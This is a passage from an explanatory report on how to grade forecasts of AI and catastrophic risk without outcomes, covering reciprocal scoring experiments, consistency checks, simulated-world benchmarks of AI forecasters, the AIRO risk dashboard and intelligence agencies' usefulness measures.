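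The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the other panel's median. If that median is 1% for judgment B, the yearly risk of an AI-caused disaster, someone who said 4% loses nine times as much as someone who said 2%. The researchers use the median because a few extreme answers barely change it.

Nobody on either panel knows the true risk, but everyone knows that the other panel consists of skilled people trying to estimate it. A forecaster with no other information about what that panel will say can do no better than report their own best estimate of the risk.

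The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Keynes meant the comparison as a criticism, because the players end up studying one another instead of the faces. Reciprocal scoring works only if studying the question is the best way to predict the other forecasters' answers.

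### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues use an example to show how the method could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

This game has three simple equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing only their own answer. All three players can say 0, all can say 100 million, or all can say 500 million. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna loses the prize by doing the modelling. The organiser can't reject the lazy answers, because the organiser doesn't know which answer careful work would produce.

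Two assumptions remove the lazy equilibria. The first is that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does. The second is that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. This holds for any number of players, even if nobody knows which player is the careful one.

That result holds only if a single mismatch destroys the prize. In the real method, the target is a median. If eleven members of a panel of twelve say 0, the median is 0 however carefully the twelfth works, and lazy answers still score best. Forecasters therefore need to believe that most of the other panel will work hard. Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting superforecasters, who have reputations to protect, and requiring visible contributions to team discussions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*,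 a blog post about the method, adds that the forecasters must all know that the others are good, and know that the others know it.

The second assumption looks weak for AI risk. In the 22-person study, the two groups' median estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100 after eight weeks of work. When careful people disagree that much, a forecaster has to guess which view most of the other panel holds.

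The researchers also give a mathematical model, in which forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Their best report is

(α × estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π).

Each forecaster in the model sees independent and unbiased evidence, so their best estimate of the truth is also their best guess of the others' forecasts. They report that number, and a bigger prize makes them work harder to get it right. If the estimate and the guess differ, the prize gives the forecaster a reason to report something other than what they believe.

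### An experiment with questions that resolved

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten questions about June 30, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes each won $100. In the reciprocal group, the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a superforecaster panel each won $100. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. Another 17 superforecasters answered the same questions under the Brier group's rules.

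The table gives the median standardised error in each group. Zero is the control group's average, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error over the full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

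On the main measure, the central forecast, the reciprocal and Brier groups were almost equal, and both clearly beat the control group. The averages, which a few very bad forecasts can shift, were a little less favourable. On average, the Brier group beat the control group by 0.18, and the reciprocal group beat it by 0.12.

The reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group on the second measure, which adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points across each person's range of possible outcomes. A forecaster gets the best expected score on this measure by entering the same number five times, so it favours narrow ranges whether or not they are justified. The Brier group's typical ranges were narrower on eight of the ten questions, so the difference is weak evidence that reciprocal scoring makes forecasts worse.

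The reciprocal group doesn't seem to have had any special insight into the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast for new cases in India was about 75,000, while the reciprocal group's was 122,000 and the Brier group's was 118,000. The reciprocal group probably gave their own best guesses, as the theory predicts.

However, the experiment tested an easy version of the method. All the questions resolved within four weeks, so the participants could look up recent figures and extend them. They were also predicting a panel that wasn't predicting them, so they had less reason to fear that everyone would settle on an answer that took little effort. And the superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes accurately, whereas on a question like judgment B, two panels would have only each other's forecasts to predict.

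### Pandemic policies and judgment C

The researchers' second study used two panels that did predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, each panel of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They also estimated how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, if the government introduced it immediately and nothing else changed.

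The immediate start avoids a trap in ordinary conditional forecasts, which judgment C, about a security rule and model theft, illustrates well. Suppose the threat from foreign spies is equally likely to be serious or mild, and the rule really does halve the risk either way:

| | Serious threat | Mild threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without the rule | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of theft with the rule | 20% | 5% |
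| Chance that the government adopts the rule | 80% | 20% |

If the government adopts the rule, the threat is probably serious, and the chance of theft is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If it doesn't, the threat is probably mild, and the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. An official who compared these two conditional forecasts, both accurate, would conclude that the rule was useless or slightly harmful. Forecasters who instead assume that the government imposes the rule today, regardless of the threat, would estimate that it cuts the chance of theft from 25% to 12.5%.

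Reciprocal scoring can therefore give judgment C a grade, which ordinary scoring rules couldn't. Suppose an independent panel's median forecasts are 16% without the rule and 12% with it. The unit's earlier forecasts were 20% and 10%, and the sceptic's was 10% either way. The unit is closer overall, with a total squared error of 20 compared with the sceptic's 40. But a government deciding whether to adopt the rule should grade the forecasts of its effect, and on those the sceptic is closer. The panel thinks the rule cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, while the unit forecasts a cut of 10 points and the sceptic forecasts none, so the unit misses by 6 points and the sceptic by 4.

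In a later report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend stating such effects as absolute reductions in risk. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents a hundred times as much harm as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, so an official told only that the chance would halve can't judge how much harm would be prevented.

The two pandemic teams ranked the policies in similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They ranked a combination of a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, which they expected to save more than 40,000 lives, and a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. The order the teams judged was, however,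 stricter than many that US authorities issued.

The forecasts of total deaths were much less impressive. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The error for 2020 alone was more than twice the estimated effect of the best set of policies. A team can rank policies correctly while misjudging the size of the problem, but a finance ministry would need to know both the ranking and the size.

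In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, typically differing from their belief by about 15%. That is a small distortion, but these participants had little reason to think they knew something the other team didn't.

### An error shared by both panels

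If both panels make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. Suppose each forecaster's error has a personal part and a part shared by everyone, each typically 5 percentage points. Averaging 25 forecasts shrinks the personal part to about 1 point and leaves the shared part unchanged. Two such panels would typically be 1.4 points apart, but each would be about 5 points from the truth. Close agreement therefore shows that little personal error remains, but the panels could still share a large error.

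When forecasters are paid for agreeing with each other, anyone who notices a shared mistake loses money by correcting it. For example, paying two panels of superforecasters this way in 2022 would have rewarded them for their shared underestimate of AI progress and penalised any member who expected more progress.

Panels can also agree because they read the same things. Astral Codex Ten compared the pandemic rankings with what looked like the best paper on the subject and found that they roughly matched, but noted that even a perfect match wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and copied its results.

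AI risk forecasters can copy published estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. A member of a new panel who expects the other panel to be mostly superforecasters can answer 0.38% without doing the analysis. Karger and colleagues say the method breaks down if forecasters can use what they know about the other panel's existing views as a shortcut.

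They also concede that agreement between panels "may reflect shared misconceptions", and that the danger is greatest for policy questions, which no outcome can settle. They call agreement a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard, and would trust agreement only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps predict measurable events. Their proposals include asking every long-range question twice, once for the forecaster's own answer and once for a prediction of the other panel's median, and tracking both kinds of forecast on questions that do resolve. They also suggest giving the panels explanations that have already improved accuracy on short-range questions.

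These are sensible precautions against mistakes that also affect short-range questions. They would do little about a shared mistake in estimating how many people an AI-assisted attack in the 2040s would kill.

A different response is to choose panels that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. A grader could ask the example unit to predict the median forecast of AI sceptics and the median forecast of people worried about AI. A good score would show that the unit understands both sides, which is useful to know when its estimate is thirty times its rival's. But in the 22-person study, people on both sides could already summarise their opponents' arguments, and this did little to settle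 who was right.

### Secret evidence

Suppose the example unit receives a classified report that a hostile group is close to building an AI-assisted weapon. The unit raises its estimate for judgment B from 3% to 10%. The other panel, which hasn't seen the report, stays at 3%.

The unit's squared error is 0.07² = 0.0049 if it reports 10% and zero if it reports 3%, so it gets its best grade by withholding the most important thing it knows.

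If the unit thinks there is some chance r that the other panel has the same evidence and has also moved to 10%, its best report is 3% + r × 7%, or 3.7% when r is 10%. Caring about the truth brings the report somewhat closer to 10%. In the researchers' model, a unit that gives equal weight to the truth and the prize, and expects the others to stay at 3%, would report 6.5%.

Karger and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave the example of a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language. Their solution is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should then assume that the other team knows about it.

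This is a good reply for public information, but it depends heavily on each person having a 10% chance of finding the article. If that chance is only 1%, the whole team misses it 61% of the time. Anyone who does find it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

The reply doesn't hold for classified work. People need a security clearance to see a secret report, and an agency makes that decision for everyone at once. If nobody on the other panel has clearance, all 50 members will miss the report, and adding thousands more without clearance wouldn't help. Astral Codex Ten compares the incentive to ignore private information to a ban on insider trading, which most people support, but governments pay intelligence agencies to find and use inside information.

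AI companies' secrets create the same difficulty. METR saw evidence about Anthropic's research that the public didn't. A METR forecaster graded on agreement with outsiders would have had to ignore that evidence to score well.

A government could give both panels clearance and the same classified file. The unit would then have a reason to take the report seriously, since the other panel would be reading it too. This would test how well the unit interprets secret evidence but not how well it finds any. Agencies would also rarely let dozens of people see their most sensitive material. The few people with access would probably know one another, which makes it easier for friends on opposite panels to cheat by agreeing on a number. Karger and colleagues would keep membership anonymous and add more panels to prevent this, but both are hard to do in a small secret office.

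Another option is to grade today's forecast against a later panel's estimate. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of prediction markets in which people bet on what the market will say five years later, and so on until the question resolves. If the unit thinks there is a 60% chance that the secret will be out by the time the later panel meets, its best report rises to 3% + 0.6 × 7% = 7.2%. This would help with secrets that become public within a few years, but it would also penalise a unit whose warning had led the government to stop the hostile group, because the later panel would estimate a smaller danger.

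### Bayesian truth serum and proxy scoring rules

Two related methods also produce a grade without an outcome, but they make different assumptions.

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of the share of other people who will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents say the yearly risk in judgment B is above 1%, but the typical prediction was 25%. Their answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and the majority's answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. An informed minority can therefore outscore the majority, which is much harder when answers are scored by their closeness to the median.

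The method assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as a sign of how common it is. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But honest answers can still be wrong. The method also wouldn't help a unit that was the only one to have seen a secret report, because an answer that only one respondent gives is unlikely to be surprisingly common.

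Proxy scoring rules, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues described in 2017, keep an ordinary scoring rule but replace the missing outcome with an estimate, such as the average forecast of a trusted crowd. If the rule uses squared error, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly as long as the estimate is right on average, even if it is noisy. If the estimate is 2 percentage points too low, the forecast that scores best is also 2 points too low. Reciprocal scoring is close to a proxy rule that uses the other panel's median as the estimate, so it has the same weakness.

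### Who predicted others best in 2022

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts of events after 2030, asking participants to predict what both the experts and the superforecasters would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38% overall, but 0.088% among the top fifth at predicting others' forecasts.

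This could mean that better judges are less worried. Some support comes from research cited by Karger and colleagues, which suggests that skill at predicting others' forecasts helps identify accurate forecasters.

But a simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, and most participants gave low probabilities. Someone who put the risk at 0.4% and expected superforecasters to agree would have been almost exactly right about their forecasts, while someone who put it at 20% and made the same assumption would have been badly wrong, whatever the true risk. In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it.

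The superforecasters did better than the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known one another's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range risk estimates, which also gives little support to the idea that better judges are less worried. A government shouldn't lower its estimate of AI risk because of which forecasters were best at predicting the others' answers.

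### Consistency checks

A grader can also check whether a team's forecasts obey the laws of probability. This test requires no other forecasters and works on the day a report appears. In judgment B, for instance, the example unit puts the risk of a disaster at 3% a year. If that risk holds every year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If another chapter of the unit's report puts the ten-year risk at 10%, at least one of the two figures must be wrong, and the grader can tell without knowing anything about AI.

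People often judge an event to be less likely than a narrower event it includes. Karger and colleagues describe forecasters who think a war is less likely in the next three years than in one of those years alone, or less likely anywhere in the world than in a single region. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled teammates who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

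Large groups of experts can be inconsistent too. In the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. This gap makes little sense, because a machine that is better at every task can do every job, and both questions asked what machines would be able to do, not when employers would start using them.

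Karger and colleagues think consistency checks are most valuable where outcomes are scarce and probabilities are close to zero, as with catastrophic risks. They would also use these checks to find value judgments hidden in policy advice. For example, a team could consider whether to keep spending $10 billion a year on an existing asteroid monitoring system, and then whether to start spending the same amount on a new one. If it supports the first but not the second, it probably prefers existing programmes for reasons unrelated to asteroids.

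Some evidence suggests that more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published an experiment in which intelligence analysts estimated probabilities for an invented problem with known correct answers. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61%, but only part of the gain came from consistency, because averaging usually helps by itself. Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

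Neither result concerned forecasts decades ahead, and the link would probably weaken if teams knew that graders were checking for consistency. An inconsistent report may now reflect careless thinking, but a team that expects the test can use a spreadsheet to make its numbers consistent without thinking any harder about the risk.

Consistent forecasts can also all be false. Paleka and colleagues describe a gambler who stakes everything on one election result. The gambler's answers are perfectly consistent with each other, but they are all wrong if the guess is wrong. An AI risk team could similarly base its forecasts on the assumption that progress will stop in 2028. The checks also cannot show which of the two estimates in judgment B is more accurate. The example unit could report 3% a year and 26% a decade, its rival could report 0.1% and 1%, and both would pass.

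## Testing forecasters on simulated worlds

Graders can avoid waiting years for real outcomes by testing forecasters on a simulated world. A grader runs a simulation, pauses it, shows forecasters a report on its state and asks what will happen next. The grader then reruns it from that point a thousand times with different random numbers. If an earthquake strikes in 15 of those runs, its probability was about 1.5%, and the grader can compare each forecast with that figure instead of a single outcome.

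The grader can also restart the same world with and without a policy. Nobody can do this in the real world for judgment C, the claim that a security rule would halve the chance of model theft.

### The FOCUS programme

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded the ACE tournament, tried this approach in a programme called FOCUS. The programme dealt with counterfactual forecasts, which are claims about what would have happened in different circumstances. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that agencies depend on such claims when they draw lessons from a failure. For example, a review might conclude that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. The dispute over whether better rules would have prevented the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons also rests on a counterfactual, which cannot be tested by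 rerunning the events of 2002.

FOCUS planned to rerun games of Civilization, a strategy game about building empires, with the computer controlling the players. Forecasters would read a report of a game and predict how it would have gone if something had been different. IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. Its summary gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was or which methods produced it. IARPA also says that earlier research had found best practices drawn from experience to be "generally ineffective". Most analysts said they would rather have experienced reviewers draw lessons from past reports than keep score. If the earlier research is right, agencies should be wary of relying on such reviews.

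### How ForecastBench-Sim works

In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, applied the idea to 24 AI models. Most of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute. They used two games and a disease model:

| | Micropolis | Freeciv | Starsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | A city with no mayor, from the game SimCity | Five rival civilisations, from a free version of Civilization | An epidemic among 5,000 people |
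| Number of worlds | 15 cities | 8 games | 4 outbreaks |
| Paused at | Years 20 and 30 | Turn 60 | Day 20 |
| Forecasts look ahead | 3 to 10 years | 30 to 150 turns | 20 to 40 days |
| Replays | 1,000 from each pause | 1,000 from each pause | 1,000 for each level of vaccination |
| Main use | Rare events | Updating on a new fact | Effects of a policy |

The models saw only a written report. For a city, it included a log of past disasters and figures such as population over time. The researchers then asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four future dates, on topics such as disasters and population growth. Each model answered 3,000 questions about the cities.

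In an earlier version of the test, from June, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used only Freeciv and scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck affected the scores, as it does in the real world. The thousand replays in the later version remove most of that effect.

### Excess loss

Graders can find an event's true probability, q, by replaying the simulation. They can then calculate a forecaster's excess loss, which is the forecaster's expected penalty minus the penalty that even a perfect forecaster would expect.

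For a forecast of p, the Brier version is (p − q)². For rare events, Lee and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which separates small probabilities better:

excess loss = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1.5%.

- A forecast of 5% has an excess loss of 0.015 × log₂(0.015/0.05) + 0.985 × log₂(0.985/0.95) = −0.026 + 0.051 = 0.025 bits.
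- A forecast of 30% has an excess loss of −0.065 + 0.485 = 0.42 bits, about 17 times as much.
- A forecast of 0.1% has an excess loss of 0.059 − 0.020 = 0.039 bits. It does worse than 5% because it is too low by a factor of fifteen, while 5% is too high by a factor of about three.

A thousand replays are enough to test a forecast of 3% but not one of 0.1%. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that it never happens in a thousand replays (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 100,000 replays, the estimate of a 0.1% risk would typically be within 10% of the true value. A ten-year replay of a city takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so running that many would take about three hours.

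### Rare events in the simulated cities

In the city simulator, every model overestimated rare events, which Lee and colleagues defined as those with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did as well as a forecaster who said 5% every time, although that forecaster has the unfair advantage of knowing that all the events are rare. More capable models overestimated less.

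Some of this bias comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose half of all events have a probability of 1% and half have 31%, and nothing in the report distinguishes them. The best forecast is 16% for every event. A grader who looks only at the 1% events will find the forecasts 15 percentage points too high, even though the forecaster did nothing wrong. A result from Freeciv fits this explanation. The models overestimated rare events there too, but they underestimated events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, giving an average forecast of 31% when the average true probability was 50%.

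The size of the bias also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. In a smaller test with eight models, forecasts of rare events were 15 points too high when the researchers asked one question at a time and 7 points too high when they asked 50 together. The instructions used 0.65 to show the answer format, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions it received one at a time.

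### New facts and policies

In Freeciv, the researchers asked for the probability of an event, revealed one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that two civilisations had gone to war or that one had lost three cities, and asked again. The correct second answer is the share of replays with that fact in which the event happened.

Where the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount. Across all the questions, forecasts moved by about 18 points on average, while the true probabilities moved by about 7. Only seven of the 24 models became more accurate overall. Some of the updates that looked easiest reduced accuracy the most. For example, when a model learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and had to predict how many it would have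 later, its forecast usually got worse.

Asking again without revealing anything moved forecasts by less than 3 points on average, so the models were mostly reacting to the facts.

Starsim is closer to judgment C. In one outbreak, 431 people had caught the disease by day 20. If a quarter of the population was vaccinated on day 21, about 860 more people typically caught it by day 40. The figure was about 390 with half vaccinated and 55 with 90% vaccinated. The grader knows the effect because each outbreak continues from the same state under every policy. Nearly all the models' forecasts for the vaccinated population were better than their no-vaccine forecasts would have been, so the models made some use of the policy. The scores don't measure how well they predicted its effect, because a model can also do well by predicting the underlying epidemic accurately.

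### How often simple methods won

Lee and colleagues compared the models with methods that need almost no judgment. For a yes-or-no question, the simple forecast was the average probability of the same kind of event in the other simulated worlds. For a quantity, it was usually the current value plus the typical change in those worlds.

| Task | Simple method | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City: events of 5–95% | Average in other cities | 17 of 24 |
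| City: rare events | Average in other cities | 16 of 24 |
| City: quantities | Typical change in other cities | 11 of 24 |
| Freeciv: events of 5–95% | Average in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv: rare events | Average in other games | 9 of 24 |
| Freeciv: quantities | Typical change in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv: after a new fact | Average in other games, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic without vaccine | Standard epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |
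| Epidemic with vaccine | Typical spread elsewhere without vaccine | 23 of 23 |

Most of these comparisons put the models at a disadvantage, since they had no information about how the other worlds turned out. The epidemic equations are a fairer comparison because they use only numbers printed in the report, and they still beat 17 of the 24 models.

The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting for each model whose setting they could control. When they raised the setting for seven models on 200 Freeciv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster who said 50% every time. More reasoning might help more on other tasks.

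### AIRO's weekly estimates of catastrophe

AI models already forecast the dangers that risk teams worry about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard launched in September 2026, runs every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

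The main forecast is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement, compares AIRO's figures with those of experts on the institute's human panel, LEAP, who answered a similar question in May and June.

| By the end of | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
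| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The panel's questions also covered smaller harms and several scenarios for AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

None of these figures can settle judgment B, because a catastrophe on AIRO's scale would kill around 800 million people, while the example unit and its rival disagree about disasters that kill more than a million.

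The institute's main argument for trusting AIRO is that the best models now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts about real events. It adds that models can answer many more questions than people without tiring, and can update their forecasts as the news changes. It describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people.

Other evidence supports the claim about accuracy. De Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, concludes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the models couldn't compete with them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap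 small enough to be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

These contests show that AI models are good at forecasting ordinary events that resolve soon. To trust AIRO's figure for 2050, a reader must also assume that this skill carries over to rare and distant events. AIRO's near-term forecasts won't test that assumption. AIRO puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the first twelve months at 0.01%, so graders will learn almost nothing from a year without one.

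### What the overestimates imply for AIRO

AIRO's figures could be too high, since even the models with the lowest forecasts overestimated rare events in the simulated cities by a factor of about three. Dividing AIRO's 6% for 2050 by three would give 2%, the same as the experts' figure.

This correction would be a mistake, though. Part of the bias in the cities came from selecting events already known to be rare, and nobody selected AI catastrophe that way. AIRO's models also do their own research, while the models in the simulations worked only from a report. AIRO's models can also produce tiny probabilities, such as the 0.01%.

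On questions about AI, the known errors are in the opposite direction. Todd found that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. When AIRO's models assumed faster progress than they had forecast, their estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. If the models underestimate progress as other forecasters have, their estimates of the danger may also be too low.

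The factor of 1.42 deserves less trust than the headline figures because it comes from a conditional forecast, and in Freeciv the models often misjudged the size of such changes. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander they thought AI models were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

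The simulations therefore don't show whether AIRO's estimates are too high or too low, but they do give a reason to check how much the estimates change when the institute rewords the questions or groups them differently. The four models also come from only two companies, so they may share mistakes that taking the median won't remove, just as two panels of superforecasters can.

### Whether skill in a game carries over

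The obvious objection to all these tests is that someone can be good at predicting a game and bad at predicting AI risk. The games have fixed rules that many forecasters know. Lee and colleagues gave the models a quiz of 206 statements about how Micropolis works. Models that scored higher on the quiz were better at forecasting ordinary events in the cities, even after the researchers adjusted for general ability. After the same adjustment, quiz scores were only weakly related to how well models forecast rare events.

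Nobody knows the rules that govern AI risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is so unlike any past event that no historical record can support a numerical estimate of its probability. Testing forecasters on a simulated world can't answer this objection, because the grader can rerun the simulation to create the kind of record that AI risk lacks.

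Lee and colleagues use a comparison with real epidemics to argue that the tests reveal more general weaknesses. In Freeciv, they asked the models for a figure that the outcome should exceed no more than 25% of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time. The researchers then gave 28 models weekly counts of measles cases from American states between 1928 and 1962. For forecasts 20 weeks ahead, the real counts exceeded the equivalent figure 82% of the time. In both settings, the models underestimated how large the numbers could get.

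This is useful but fairly weak evidence that an error in a simulation can also appear in the real world. The researchers picked large outbreaks and started each forecast before the peak, which they could do only because they knew how the season ended. Cases were therefore likely to rise more than a forecaster without that knowledge would expect. The researchers also found the error while exploring the data, after their first idea about the models' lower estimates had failed. The shared error is an underestimate of large outcomes, so it does not support the idea that models overestimate rare events in the real world.

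The models' combined scores in the simulations had correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with two leaderboards for real forecasting, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench, the test AIRO's makers rely on. General ability explains much of this agreement, since more capable models do better at most things. After the researchers adjusted for general ability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none could be distinguished from zero.

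Even across the three simulators, models' scores agreed mostly because of general ability. A model that forecast cities unusually well for its general ability was not clearly better than expected at forecasting epidemics. If forecasting skill beyond general ability doesn't clearly carry over between simulations, a grader shouldn't assume that it carries over from a simulation to AI risk.

Alexander suggests a more modest use for the tests. Real events are harder to forecast than a strategy game, but the difference in difficulty between ordinary and conditional questions may be similar in both. A simulation could then show which kinds of forecast deserve less trust, even if it couldn't measure their real-world accuracy.

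### Testing the example unit and its rival

Lee and colleagues tested only AI models, but a government could give the same kind of test to people, as FOCUS did. It could give reports on a dozen paused worlds to both the example unit and its rival, and ask each for probabilities. Changing some rules without telling them would stop a unit from winning through familiarity with the game, and would test how well it works out an unfamiliar system.

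The grader should group the answers by the probability each unit gave, which avoids the bias from selecting rare events. Suppose the events that the example unit put at 3% had a true probability of 1% on average, and those that its rival put at 0.1% averaged 0.3%. The first unit would be overstating small risks and the second understating them. If the same habits affected judgment B, correcting for them would shrink the gap between the two units' estimates from a factor of thirty to about three.

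The grader could also test how the units handle secret evidence, which reciprocal scoring penalizes them for using, by giving one unit a true fact about the coming turns and checking whether its forecast moved by the right amount. For judgment C, both units could predict a policy's effect in the simulated world, and the grader would run that world with and without the policy.

If a government built a simulation of AI catastrophe itself, the designers would have to decide how often attackers try to kill a million people and how often they succeed. Those are the two questions the units can't settle, so the best score would go to the unit whose guesses were closest to the designers'.

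## Usefulness to decision-makers, and warnings that prevent the harm

A government employs a risk team to help it make decisions, so a grader could ask whether the team's reports are useful. "Useful" is ambiguous, because readers may like a report without using it, or use it without making a better decision.

### How agencies measure usefulness

Reader satisfaction is the easiest sign of usefulness to measure. US intelligence agencies attach feedback forms to their reports, as Riehle explains in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025). Few readers fill in the forms, and those who do tend to be the most or least satisfied. Briefers learn more. The person who delivers the President's Daily Brief, for example, passes the reader's comments and questions back to the analysts. But officials comment most often when they are unhappy, so analysts hear more about reports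 that failed than about reports that helped. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also surveys readers every year. In 2015, respondents were generally positive about the agencies' reports, but only 15% had seen any from the Office of Naval Intelligence.

From 1955 into the 1960s, the CIA measured use by keeping quarterly lists of estimates that had contributed to national security policy. One list includes a July 1958 estimate of how other countries would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war in the Far East. The policy paper it is listed as contributing to is dated May 1958, two months earlier. Riehle infers that the CIA must have briefed officials from a draft. That may be right, but officials could also have cited the estimate to support a policy they had already chosen, and the list would look the same either way.

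Intelligence agencies have no good measure of whether a report improved a decision. Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst, once wrote a report and a few days later saw an operation that closely matched it. The reader gave no feedback, so Riehle never found out whether the report had influenced the operation. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, says intelligence successes are "woven into successful policies in invisible ways". He cites Libya's agreement to give up its weapons of mass destruction, which looked like a victory for diplomats but followed six months of intensive intelligence work.

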